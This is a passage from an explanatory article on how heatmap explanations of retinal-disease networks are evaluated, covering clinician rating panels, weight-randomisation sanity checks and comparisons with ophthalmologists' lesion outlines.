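| CGFM, weighted | Weighted average of Grad-CAM and a patch-difference map | 3.03 | 3.36 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM with more detailed weights | 3.14 | 2.94 |
| CGFM, version 2 | Grad-CAM multiplied by a patch-difference map | 3.19 | 2.89 |
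| Self-attention | Attention in the last layers | 2.35 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by average gradients | 2.26 | 2.88 |
| CGFM, version 1 | Grad-CAM and a patch-difference map, shown as two layers | 2.72 | 2.41 |
| TRAST, version 2 | As version 1, with early and late layers shown separately | 2.10 | 2.56 |
| EL-GWAA | Attention in early and late layers, weighted by gradients | 2.45 | 2.13 |
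| HiResCAM | Grad-CAM without the averaging | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Eigen-CAM | The main pattern of variation in the features | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Score-CAM | The score when masks cover parts of the image | 1.55 | 1.03 |

The two reviewers' averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.755 across the 12 kinds. This overstates their agreement on individual maps, because averaging over 100 maps evens out many disagreements. They also differed on self-attention, which the AI specialist ranked third and the ophthalmologist seventh.

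TRAST version 1, Grad-CAM++ and a form of CGFM went on to the main comparison. The article is unclear about which form of CGFM this was.

### What the specialists preferred

Seven retina specialists, seven other ophthalmologists and seven trainees then rated the three surviving methods on ten scans. For each scan they saw the original and the three heatmaps, in random order. They rated how well the highlighted regions agreed with the AI's diagnosis, from 0 (no agreement) to 4 (very high agreement). Four of the 21 also rated 20 more scans.

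| Method | Mean | Median | Middle half of ratings | Rated 3 or 4 | Mean, 20 extra scans | Rated 3 or 4, extra scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAST | 2.49 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 61.0% | 2.33 | 36.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.67 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 24.3% | 1.53 | 16.3% |
| CGFM | 1.41 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 20.5% | 1.20 | 13.8% |

These are the specialists' raw scores, so they can be read as absolute marks, and they are not especially high. The specialists were evidently willing to reject maps, since two of the three methods averaged below the midpoint of 2 on the ten main scans, and even TRAST received a 2 or less in 39% of its ratings.

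The specialists' ratings also make the screening look lenient. The two reviewers had given all three methods averages above 3 out of 4, but the specialists gave Grad-CAM++ 1.67 and CGFM 1.41. The reviewers were screening for artefacts and anatomy, while the specialists were asked about the diagnosis. Still, a developer who had stopped after the screening could have reported that experts approved of all three methods.

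Maliagkani and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test ranks the three methods by each specialist's average scores, then checks whether the rank totals differ more than expected if no specialist had a real preference. The result was χ² = 14.34 (p = 0.00077). In follow-up comparisons, corrected for the number of tests, TRAST was rated higher than CGFM (p = 0.0006) and Grad-CAM++ (p = 0.010). Grad-CAM++ and CGFM did not differ clearly (p = 0.051).

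A small p-value does not mean that the specialists largely agreed. Kendall's W measures agreement on the ordering from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and for n raters and k methods it follows from the Friedman result:

W = χ² / (n(k − 1)) = 14.34 / (21 × 2) = 0.34

This corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.3 between two specialists' rankings. Maliagkani and colleagues call it a moderate effect. *Development and analysis of quality assessment tools*, a study of patient information materials, notes that W has no universal interpretation, but counts agreement as acceptable only when W is above 0.5.

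The test also treats the 21 specialists as the sample, so its result can be generalized only to how other specialists might rate the same ten scans. It doesn't show whether TRAST would win on other scans, and the main comparison had only two scans per disease. TRAST had the highest rating on nine of the ten and tied with Grad-CAM++ on the tenth. On the 20 extra scans, Grad-CAM++ beat TRAST five times, twice each for diabetic macular oedema and macular hole and once for drusen. The three professional groups did not differ significantly, but with seven people in each, the study could have detected only large differences.

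### How the winning map works

Maliagkani and colleagues invented TRAST themselves. It first averages the tokens of all the patches into one description of the image, g, and then measures how far each patch's token tᵢ points in a different direction. In its simplest form:

heat at patch i = 1 − cos(tᵢ, g)

A patch scores 0 if its token points the same way as the average and 1 if it is at right angles to it. TRAST combines such maps from early and late layers of the network, giving the late ones more weight, and rescales the result so that the highest-scoring patch always gets the strongest colour.

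The specialists gave TRAST their highest marks for agreement with the diagnosis, although its calculation uses neither the score nor the diagnosis. It would produce the same map whether one asked why the network diagnosed drusen or why it did not diagnose a macular hole. The map shows which patches are unusual for a given image. On a scan with one pocket of fluid, those patches will often be the fluid, and a specialist will find that consistent with the diagnosis. The tokens come from the trained network, so the map may still partly reflect what the network learned to distinguish.

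Like the 2021 panel, the specialists preferred maps with good coverage and little clutter, which a method can achieve by leaving information out. Maliagkani and colleagues describe Grad-CAM++ as more precise but say it also produced scattered spots in irrelevant places, while TRAST gave broader colouring that followed the anatomy. They acknowledge that smoother, more coherent maps may convince clinicians even when it is unclear how the maps relate to the model's reasoning.

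### Problems with the design

The screening removed maps for looking wrong before anyone had checked whether they were accurate. If the network had relied on a mark in the background of the scans, like the notch in the invented fundus case, the reviewers' instructions would have required them to give a faithful heatmap a low score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls relying on prior knowledge to judge explanations the pitfall of plausibility. Score-CAM, the only one of the 12 candidates that works by altering the image and recording the network's score, came last in the screening, but nobody tested whether it was the most faithful.

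The question put to the 21 specialists had a related weakness, because it tested the heatmap against their own reading of the scan. A specialist told that the AI had diagnosed a macular hole can look for the hole and check whether the map colours it. The article also does not separate ratings for correct and incorrect diagnoses, although the network misdiagnosed about 8% of the scans from the outside institute. Maliagkani and colleagues recommend separating them for weaker models.

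The winning method, TRAST, was the team's own. The team randomised the order of the maps and, according to the article, none of the participants knew that a new method was being tested. But the AI specialist in the screening belonged to the team. Of the 21 specialists named in the acknowledgements, one appears to be a co-author of Maliagkani and colleagues and would presumably have known about TRAST. Four others appear to have written an earlier review with members of the team. Leaving out these five would probably not reverse the result, since most of the 21 gave TRAST their highest average, but the panel was less independent than the article suggests.

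Neither study tested whether the specialists would reject a control map, meaning a heatmap known not to explain the model. The 2021 study unintentionally came close to including one with Guided Backpropagation, which the clinicians ranked second.

Maliagkani and colleagues write that their findings "reflect clinical plausibility rather than direct model interpretability". They acknowledge that they did not remove or alter highlighted regions to see whether the network's output changed. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* recommends reporting that kind of measurement and criticises the field for relying on inspection by a few clinicians.

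### Why ask clinicians at all

Panels are useful even if faithfulness has to be measured by experiments on the network, because clinicians would use the heatmaps, and a faithful map that they cannot read helps nobody. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) ask for explanations that are both technically sound and clinically useful in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. Brar concludes that the choice of method should take the experts' preferences into account in *Explainable AI for retinal OCT diagnosis*, a thesis that includes the 2021 panel.

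According to *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), clinicians can also use plausibility to check individual decisions, because a strange-looking heatmap may mean the AI has made a mistake. But the paper treats faithfulness as a prerequisite for users to understand the AI correctly. This suggests changing the order of the stages in the 2026 study to first discard the methods that fail experiments on the network and then let clinicians choose among the rest.

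Such a panel should probably include more than retina specialists. *Translating the machine*, by Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, studied how clinicians interpret AI results from OCT scans. Seven of its 27 participants were oncologists, because the AI was meant to detect eye damage from cancer drugs. An oncologist may not be able to tell whether a coloured patch is fluid or a normal layer.

The clinicians' comments may be the most useful result of these panels. The 2021 panel identified second diagnoses that were missing from the labels on some scans. All 14 clinicians also wanted the scan's position marked on a fundus photograph, so they would know which part of the retina they were looking at.

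## Heatmaps that stay the same when the network is randomised

The clinicians on the 2021 panel scored Deep Taylor decomposition and Guided Backpropagation highest, but they could not see whether those heatmaps depended on anything the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing this by destroying what a network has learned and checking whether its heatmaps change.

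### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the rest intact.

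After each step they measured how similar the new heatmap was to the original. Their measures included Spearman's rank correlation between the pixels' scores and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated patterns. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so if its heatmap is still nearly the same, the original heatmap cannot have revealed much about what the trained network had learned.

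For the label test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. The team then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test only on small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), but explained its purpose with a medical example. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the heatmaps stayed the same, the heatmaps would explain nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

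The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which Delavari and colleagues used to study sex differences in the retina, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Shuffling the labels altered the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit, which a casual viewer would find sensible.

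The original report somewhat overstated the failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in Adebayo's code had kept the maps of both failing methods identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own runs, Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, so the main finding holds.

After several steps of randomisation, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values had become scrambled. Its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the team took the signs into account, but stayed high when they ignored them.

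Adebayo and colleagues also ran the same photographs through an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The researchers warn that viewers may fall into confirmation bias. Someone who knows that the network recognised a bird and sees the bird's outline highlighted will readily assume that the network relied on the outline.

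### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains where these outlines come from. A first-layer filter becomes active when its weights at least roughly match a patch of the image, so the filters active at any patch all resemble it a little. The plain gradient adds these filters up with positive and negative multipliers, and the resemblance cancels out. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, so it adds only positive multiples of the filters, and the sum looks like the patch.

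Nie and colleagues proved that, for a small network with random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever output is being explained. The plain gradient map of the same network is approximately random noise. For a colour image and filters 3 pixels wide, about a thousand filters are enough for Guided Backpropagation to produce a fairly accurate copy of the image.

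With a trained network, the Guided Backpropagation map is only a partial copy of the image. But when Nie and colleagues used a trained network to explain different classes for one photograph of a tabby cat, this map barely changed from class to class, while the plain gradient map changed greatly. If the same happened with an OCT scan, the maps for "drusen" and "macular oedema" would look almost the same.

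### Why Deep Taylor maps hardly depend on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues applied the weight test to more methods and found that deep Taylor decomposition and several rules for relevance propagation also failed it. They identified a mathematical reason for these failures.

Deep Taylor decomposition divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below that contributed positively to it. The shares for one layer form a matrix, a grid of non-negative numbers with one column for each unit and one row for each unit in the layer below. The method multiplies the relevance by one such matrix after another, from the output back to the image.

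Suppose that each layer has two units and that every layer passes relevance down through the same matrix:

Z = [ 0.8  0.6 ]
  [ 0.2  0.4 ]

The first unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 20% to the second. The second unit passes 60% and 40% to the same two units. The method starts with all the relevance on the first output to explain diagnosis A, and on the second output to explain diagnosis B.

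| | Explaining A | Explaining B |
|---|---|---|
| At the output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After one layer | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| After two layers | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.72, 0.28) |
| After three layers | (0.752, 0.248) | (0.744, 0.256) |

Two completely different outputs produce nearly the same map. Randomising the top layer also makes little difference. If the first output unit now gives 10% to the first unit below and 90% to the second, the map for A becomes (0.724, 0.276), so the first input still gets almost three quarters of the heat. Doubling the network's score would double both numbers, but the picture would look the same because the display would rescale them.

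Multiplying the three original matrices together shows why:

Z × Z × Z = [ 0.752  0.744 ]
        [ 0.248  0.256 ]

The two columns are almost identical. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column c has rank one, and can be written as C = cγᵀ, where γᵀ is a row of numbers. For any starting relevance v,

Cv = c(γᵀv)

and since γᵀv is a single number, the result is always c, made larger or smaller. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one, even when the matrices differ, under conditions that ordinary fully connected layers satisfy. In their simulations it did so exponentially fast. The layers nearest the image determine c, and the later layers, where the network settles on a diagnosis, can then change little more than the scale of the map. Convolutional layers connect only neighbouring positions, so there the convergence across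 the whole image is slower.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. On 200 ImageNet photographs, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The converging methods gave an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods gave 0.4 to 0.8. For one photograph, a rule that keeps only positive contributions produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

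DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backpropagation rules that passed. It compares the image with a reference, such as a blurred copy, and tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each turn into the other when it passes through a negative weight. These sign changes can stop two explanations from converging. For example, if each layer multiplies relevance by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), then after three layers a start of (1, 0) becomes (−2, 2) and a start of (0, 1) becomes (−2, −2), so the two explanations still give the second input opposite signs. When Sixt and colleagues altered DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance no longer mixed, its maps converged like those of the other methods.

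Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM avoid this problem because they use true gradients, and occlusion avoids it because it only alters the image and records the score. Other researchers had tried to repair relevance propagation, for example by keeping the minus signs in the last few layers. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this repair, the last layers could brighten or dim whole regions of the map but could not change which details it highlighted within them.

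### What the specialists were scoring

The two methods that the 2021 panel rated highest therefore both fail the randomisation test, for related reasons. Each discards negative values as it works back through the network to the image. This removes the speckle that some clinicians found distracting, but also most of the map's dependence on the later layers. The clinicians' preference for clean maps may have led them to favour methods that reveal less about the network.

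Applying this finding to the panel's OCT network is an inference, because Sixt and colleagues worked with everyday photographs. It probably does apply, since their argument depends on the backpropagation rules and the type of network, and the panel's network was an ordinary convolutional one. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the network based its diagnoses on the structures the maps coloured.

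In the invented fundus case from earlier, the network's early layers would detect both the haemorrhages and the notch in the border, since both have sharp outlines. The later layers would learn to rely on the notch. A heatmap method that hardly depends on the later layers would colour whatever the early layers detected, including the haemorrhages, so the ophthalmologist would see nothing wrong.

Sixt and colleagues accept that the insensitivity may do little harm in some applications, such as identifying Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, where small local features predict the disease and the image contains no conflicting evidence. An OCT scan with a single pocket of fluid may be similar. The insensitivity matters more on a scan with both drusen and fluid, because a doctor would want to know which of them led to the diagnosis.

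### Why edges look credible on a retinal scan

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer to see how outlines arise. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which positions of the filter around it are active. In an evenly grey area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so a line appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

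Retinal disease creates many edges in images. On an OCT scan, the retinal layers bend and break, and in a fundus photograph, haemorrhages and exudates stand out against the orange background. A program that only detected edges, with no information about disease, would still mark many of the places a retina specialist looks at. This may be why the clinicians in the 2021 study noticed that nearly all the methods mainly coloured lesion boundaries.

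Sundararajan and colleagues may be right that their diabetic retinopathy network focuses on lesion boundaries, but a heatmap from a randomised copy of the network would have helped to show whether the highlighting there came from the training or from the photograph itself.

Scoring healthy scans, which the 2021 panel did not do, would also help to identify heatmaps that only follow edges. A normal retina has many sharp boundaries between its layers, and such a heatmap would colour them even though a specialist would see no reason to.

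### Objections to the tests

Some of the sharpest replies came from the inventors of the methods being tested. A workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that Integrated Gradients maps stayed nearly the same after randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly, who had developed the method, later defended it in *A Note about* (2018).

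Sundararajan and Taly traced the result to two choices in the workshop paper's analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that had to score zero. Black pixels always score zero against a black baseline, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers correlate above 0.8 if the same half of the entries is zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gives. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

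So Integrated Gradients does respond to the weights. OCT scans also have large dark areas, which could inflate the correlation in the same way if the test is repeated on them. But clinicians judge heatmaps by eye, and a randomised network's map can still look convincing if the display ignores the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A digit is the only object in its image, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and a correct method would then give similar maps for both. They built tasks with known answers. In one, each image showed an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, beside one that did not, such as a baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the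 espresso with the trained network, but highlighted both objects with an untrained one. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can reflect training. The worry about different diagnoses remains, because the network did not need to recognise the baboon in this task. A network that has learned several diseases has to detect signs of all of them, so its map for one disease might also include signs of the others. A suitable test in ophthalmology would be to use scans that show two diseases and make a separate map for each disease.

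Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a more technical case. Several of them had helped to invent relevance propagation, but their argument stands on its own. They point out that the test rewards noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how far two patches vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each varies, and C is a small constant. If a method produces unrelated random speckle each time, σ_AB is about zero and so is the similarity. The method gets an excellent result although its maps contain no information. Plain gradients in deep networks are known to resemble noise, which may account for part of their good performance.

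Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top does not erase everything, because units that were strongly active below the random layers still tend to dominate the output. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, by their formula the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted sum. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer leaves much of the output intact. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

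Binder and colleagues back this up with an occlusion experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the regions ranked highest in each heatmap with blurred patches and recorded how far the network's score fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. So the highlighted regions did affect the networks' output. But on a photograph with one main object, any map that outlines the object may do well, whether or not it reflects the later layers. They still accept that a heatmap should change with the network's weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

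### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the randomisation test. The "smooth" version adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting heatmaps before comparing them, so that speckle no longer improves a method's score. Gradient methods did worse under this version, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected.

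The "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps directly. It measures how disordered each one is, using the entropy ξ of its scores, which is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. The result is the relative increase:

q = (ξ after randomising − ξ before) / ξ before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, q is 0.5. The idea is that a randomised network has nothing to explain, so its map should become less orderly. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient under this version.

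The new ranking is not reliable enough to treat as correct. In some settings a map of random scores ranked above Grad-CAM and one form of relevance propagation. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are, and the original and both repairs scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They found that every method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all passed in the yes-or-no sense, but they judged that all performed poorly in absolute terms. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on how much change is required.

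### A 2025 account of the clean maps

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for both Guided Backpropagation and Deep Taylor decomposition. Generalising an argument by Nie and colleagues, they propose that a method that filters out negative signals adds up the patterns of active units, and that the sum points towards the input. Each layer that does this strengthens the effect in the next. This also happens with random weights, so the map stays the same when the network is randomised.

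Zheng and colleagues tested this against the older theories. If strongly active units explained why the maps survive randomisation, as Binder and colleagues suggest, maps made from weakly active units should look different. But maps made from only the top 10% of active units were the same as maps made from only the bottom 10% when both started from the higher layers. Zheng and colleagues also deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They count this against the rank-one theory, which they take to predict no change. This result is less decisive than it looks, because deleting that many weights may break the conditions of Sixt's theorem.

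On their account, the maps still show roughly which parts of the image got through a trained network's filtering, because the background fades and the edges of the main object remain. Zheng and colleagues also fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a network in place of the original images. When the network's decision stayed much the same, the original decision was more likely to be correct.

A clinician who scores such a map is looking at something closer to a filtered copy of the scan than to an explanation of the network's output. The copy will tend to look sensible whenever the scan shows clear disease.

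### What a pass is worth

A heatmap passes the weight test if it changes when the weights do. If a method always draws the same map from the same network and image, passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that the hot regions are the ones that mattered. Grad-CAM passes, yet averaging its gradients can put the brightest spot in a place with no influence on the score, as in the earlier four-cell example. A method that drew new random speckle each time would also pass, although its maps would not depend on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

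A clear failure on the randomisation test is informative because a heatmap that stays the same when the network's last layers are randomised cannot help anyone find a fault in those layers, however many specialists approve of it. The map may still mark lesions accurately, and a clinic could use it for that, but a lesion detector would do the same job without being presented as an explanation of the diagnosis.

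Most of these experiments used convolutional networks and pictures of everyday objects, digits or clothing. Researchers have also run randomisation tests on networks that analyse bone radiographs. The weight test takes little work to repeat on any medical network because it needs no new labels or clinicians.

The formula for TRAST, the method that won the 2026 comparison on a transformer, does not use the final layer, which turns tokens into scores for the six diagnoses. Randomising that layer would therefore make the diagnoses worthless but leave every TRAST map unchanged, which explains part of the result.

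## Heatmaps compared with ophthalmologists' outlines of lesions

Clinicians who score a finished heatmap can be swayed by how clean it looks. They can instead outline the lesions on the plain scan, and researchers can then calculate how well a heatmap matches the outlines. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) did this for two eye diseases in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*. They also removed parts of the scans to see which ones the networks depended on, which neither of the panel studies did.

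### Two diseases and fourteen methods

One group of networks was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy in fundus photographs, using 92,364 labelled photographs from two public collections for training and internal checks. The other was trained to detect active neovascular macular degeneration, in which abnormal vessels leak fluid into or under the retina, using 3,762 OCT slices from 70 patients at the University Eye Hospital in Tübingen. The team used two common convolutional networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and later repeated the work with a newer one, EfficientNet. On new images, the networks were correct about 86% of the time for retinopathy and 92% for macular degeneration.

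For each disease and architecture, the team trained five copies of the network and averaged their outputs and heatmaps. On one photograph, two of the five ResNet50 copies highlighted a soft exudate (a pale patch of damaged nerve fibres) that the other three did not, although all five diagnosed it correctly.

The 14 attribution methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, the older, related DeconvNet, deep Taylor decomposition and seven versions of relevance propagation. They did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion.

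The retinopathy outlines came from IDRiD, a public Indian collection. Specialists had already marked the microaneurysms, haemorrhages, and hard and soft exudates pixel by pixel in 81 of its photographs, so the heatmaps could not have influenced their markings. For macular degeneration, one ophthalmologist outlined the fluid on 73 OCT slices, and the comparison used 52 of them.

### Measuring the overlap

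Ayhan and colleagues measured localisation accuracy with the Dice loss:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ RᵢSᵢ / (Σ Rᵢ² + Σ Sᵢ²)

Here Rᵢ is the heatmap's value at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and Sᵢ is 1 inside the expert's outline and 0 outside it. A perfect match gives a loss of 0, and a map that misses the outline completely gives 1.

The original heatmaps were almost too sparse to read, so the team chose a threshold for each map, gave full colour to every pixel above it, and scaled up the weaker pixels in proportion. An invented strip of six pixels shows how this affects the loss.

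| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's outline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Original heatmap | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Full colour from 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Full colour from 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.143 |

For the original heatmap, Σ RᵢSᵢ is 0.4 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.6. The squares add up to 1.24 for the heatmap and 3 for the outline, so the loss is 1 − 3.2/4.24 = 0.245. Changing only how the heatmap is displayed reduces the loss by more than half.

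The team tried 20 display settings for every combination of method, network and disease, kept the setting whose heatmaps best matched the experts' outlines, and reported results on the same images. The comparison between methods is still fair because each was tuned the same way, but the reported overlap is a best case.

The inflation may be modest. Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared ten methods on the same 81 photographs, using a different measure of overlap. They chose their settings on 54 photographs and tested the best combination on the other 27, where its score fell only from 0.51 to 0.48.

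### Removing the scan patch by patch

The second part of the study was a perturbation test, which checks whether the model's output falls when the highlighted regions are altered. Ayhan and colleagues divided each scan into square patches and ranked them by the total heat in each. They replaced the patches with random noise, starting with the hottest, and recorded the network's output for "diseased" as they went. For comparison, they also replaced patches in random order. If a heatmap is faithful, replacing patches in order of heat should lower the output much faster than replacing them at random.

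They then treated the expert's outline as another heatmap, with a value of 1 inside the lesions and 0 elsewhere. This let them compare the areas a doctor considers important with those the heatmap highlights, using the network's output as the measure.

The patches differed greatly in size between the two diseases. The team divided each fundus photograph into 64 patches and compared the methods after removing 40 of them, or 62.5% of the picture. They divided each OCT slice into 14,080 patches and compared the methods after removing 800, or about 6%.

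The table gives the results for some of the methods, averaged over ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The overlap columns show how much each method's Dice loss exceeded that of Guided Backpropagation, which had the lowest. The removal columns show how much further the output fell than with random removal, so higher is better.

| Map | Overlap, retinopathy | Overlap, macular degeneration | Removal, retinopathy | Removal, macular degeneration |
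|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | lowest loss | lowest loss | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.01 | +0.07 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Deep Taylor | +0.06 | +0.05 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.06 | +0.10 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient | +0.07 | +0.16 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| DeconvNet | +0.13 | +0.23 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Expert's outline | | | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Guided Backpropagation did best overall, though some of its leads were small enough to be due to chance, including those over SmoothGrad for retinopathy and deep Taylor decomposition for macular degeneration. Integrated Gradients came first in the removal test for macular degeneration, but not by a significant margin. Ayhan and colleagues call Guided Backpropagation the method of choice for retinal images.

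Even the best maps were far from matching the outlines. The preprint plots the average losses but does not list their values. The plots' scales run from 0.70 to 1 for retinopathy and from 0.50 to 1 for macular degeneration.

SmoothGrad's results for retinopathy show how far localisation accuracy and faithfulness can differ. Its maps overlapped the outlines almost as well as Guided Backpropagation's did, but removing the patches it ranked highest lowered the output by only 0.12 more than removing random patches. Its maps often coloured blood vessels and the optic disc. The team adds that tuning the display enlarged the coloured areas and narrowed the gap in overlap between the two methods.

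The expert's outline contains no information about the network, yet for retinopathy it did about as well in the removal test as the best heatmaps. A map can therefore pass this test just by marking lesions, and the test could not reliably distinguish the outline from an explanation of the network. Ayhan and colleagues suggest that the large patches and widespread lesions hid the differences between the maps.

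### The fovea that no expert had marked

For macular degeneration, removing patches in the order given by the expert's outline or by the heatmaps at first lowered the model's output equally fast. Once the outlined fluid was gone, the output stopped falling with the expert's outline, because every remaining patch had a value of zero and the order of removal was essentially random. With the heatmaps, it kept falling. After 800 patches, the output had fallen 0.78 further with Integrated Gradients than with random removal, compared with 0.53 further with the expert's outline.

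Besides the fluid that the ophthalmologist had outlined, the heatmaps coloured the fovea, which no expert had marked. Ayhan and colleagues conclude that the networks used the fovea too, probably because leaking fluid changes its contour. This is the study's best evidence that heatmaps can reveal something about a network that a doctor's outline cannot. A panel asked whether the colour lay on the fluid might well have rated these maps lower for colouring the fovea.

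The evidence for the fovea in particular is weaker, because the team identified it by looking at the maps and did not test the output with only the fovea covered and the fluid left visible. Some of the further fall could come from fluid that the ophthalmologist had missed or from tissue around the outlined pockets. The expert's outline was also at a disadvantage because it does not rank the patches beyond its edge, as a heatmap does.

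### The winner that ignores the diagnosis

Guided Backpropagation had also come second with the 2021 panel, although its maps hardly change when researchers randomise a network's last layers. Ayhan and colleagues acknowledge that its maps also barely depend on the class they are meant to explain, probably because the final layers influence them less. They recommend investigating the method further because it had performed well in their study and others. That is reasonable, but good agreement with experts does not show that the maps explain the network's decisions, since a filtered copy of the scan would agree with experts too.

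The study could not have detected this weakness, because each network chose only between diseased and healthy, and every scan in the comparison was diseased. A method that draws the same map for every diagnosis is not penalized when there is only one disease to explain. A comparison with an edge detector would have been useful, but the team compared the methods only with random maps and the experts' outlines.

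Some evidence favours the method. In macular degeneration it beat the expert's outline by 0.21 in the removal test, so it was not just finding the fluid the expert had outlined. Its maps also differed between the five copies of a network, which suggests that they reflected some of what each copy had learned.

With EfficientNet, Guided Backpropagation still produced maps, but they were no longer clearly better than those of other gradient methods for either disease. Its rule is designed for ReLU, which EfficientNet replaces with swish, a smooth function that lets some negative values through. Relevance propagation did worst in both tests. The team had to drop deep Taylor decomposition because their software did not support it for this network, and two versions of relevance propagation because of numerical errors. EfficientNet was about as accurate as the older networks, but a developer who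 adopts a newer classifier cannot assume that the recommended heatmap method will still work.

Van Craenendonck and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the network. Guided Backpropagation worked best for ResNet50, while Grad-CAM worked best for InceptionV3 and for VGG16, another convolutional network. Grad-CAM with VGG16 gave the best result overall.

### Which scans counted, and who outlined them

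The team kept only scans that the networks had classified correctly, because a heatmap for a wrong diagnosis might be misleading. All 81 fundus photographs qualified, probably because most showed severe and widespread disease, but only 52 of the 71 usable OCT slices did. The comparison, like the 2021 panel, therefore doesn't show how the heatmaps look when the network is wrong.

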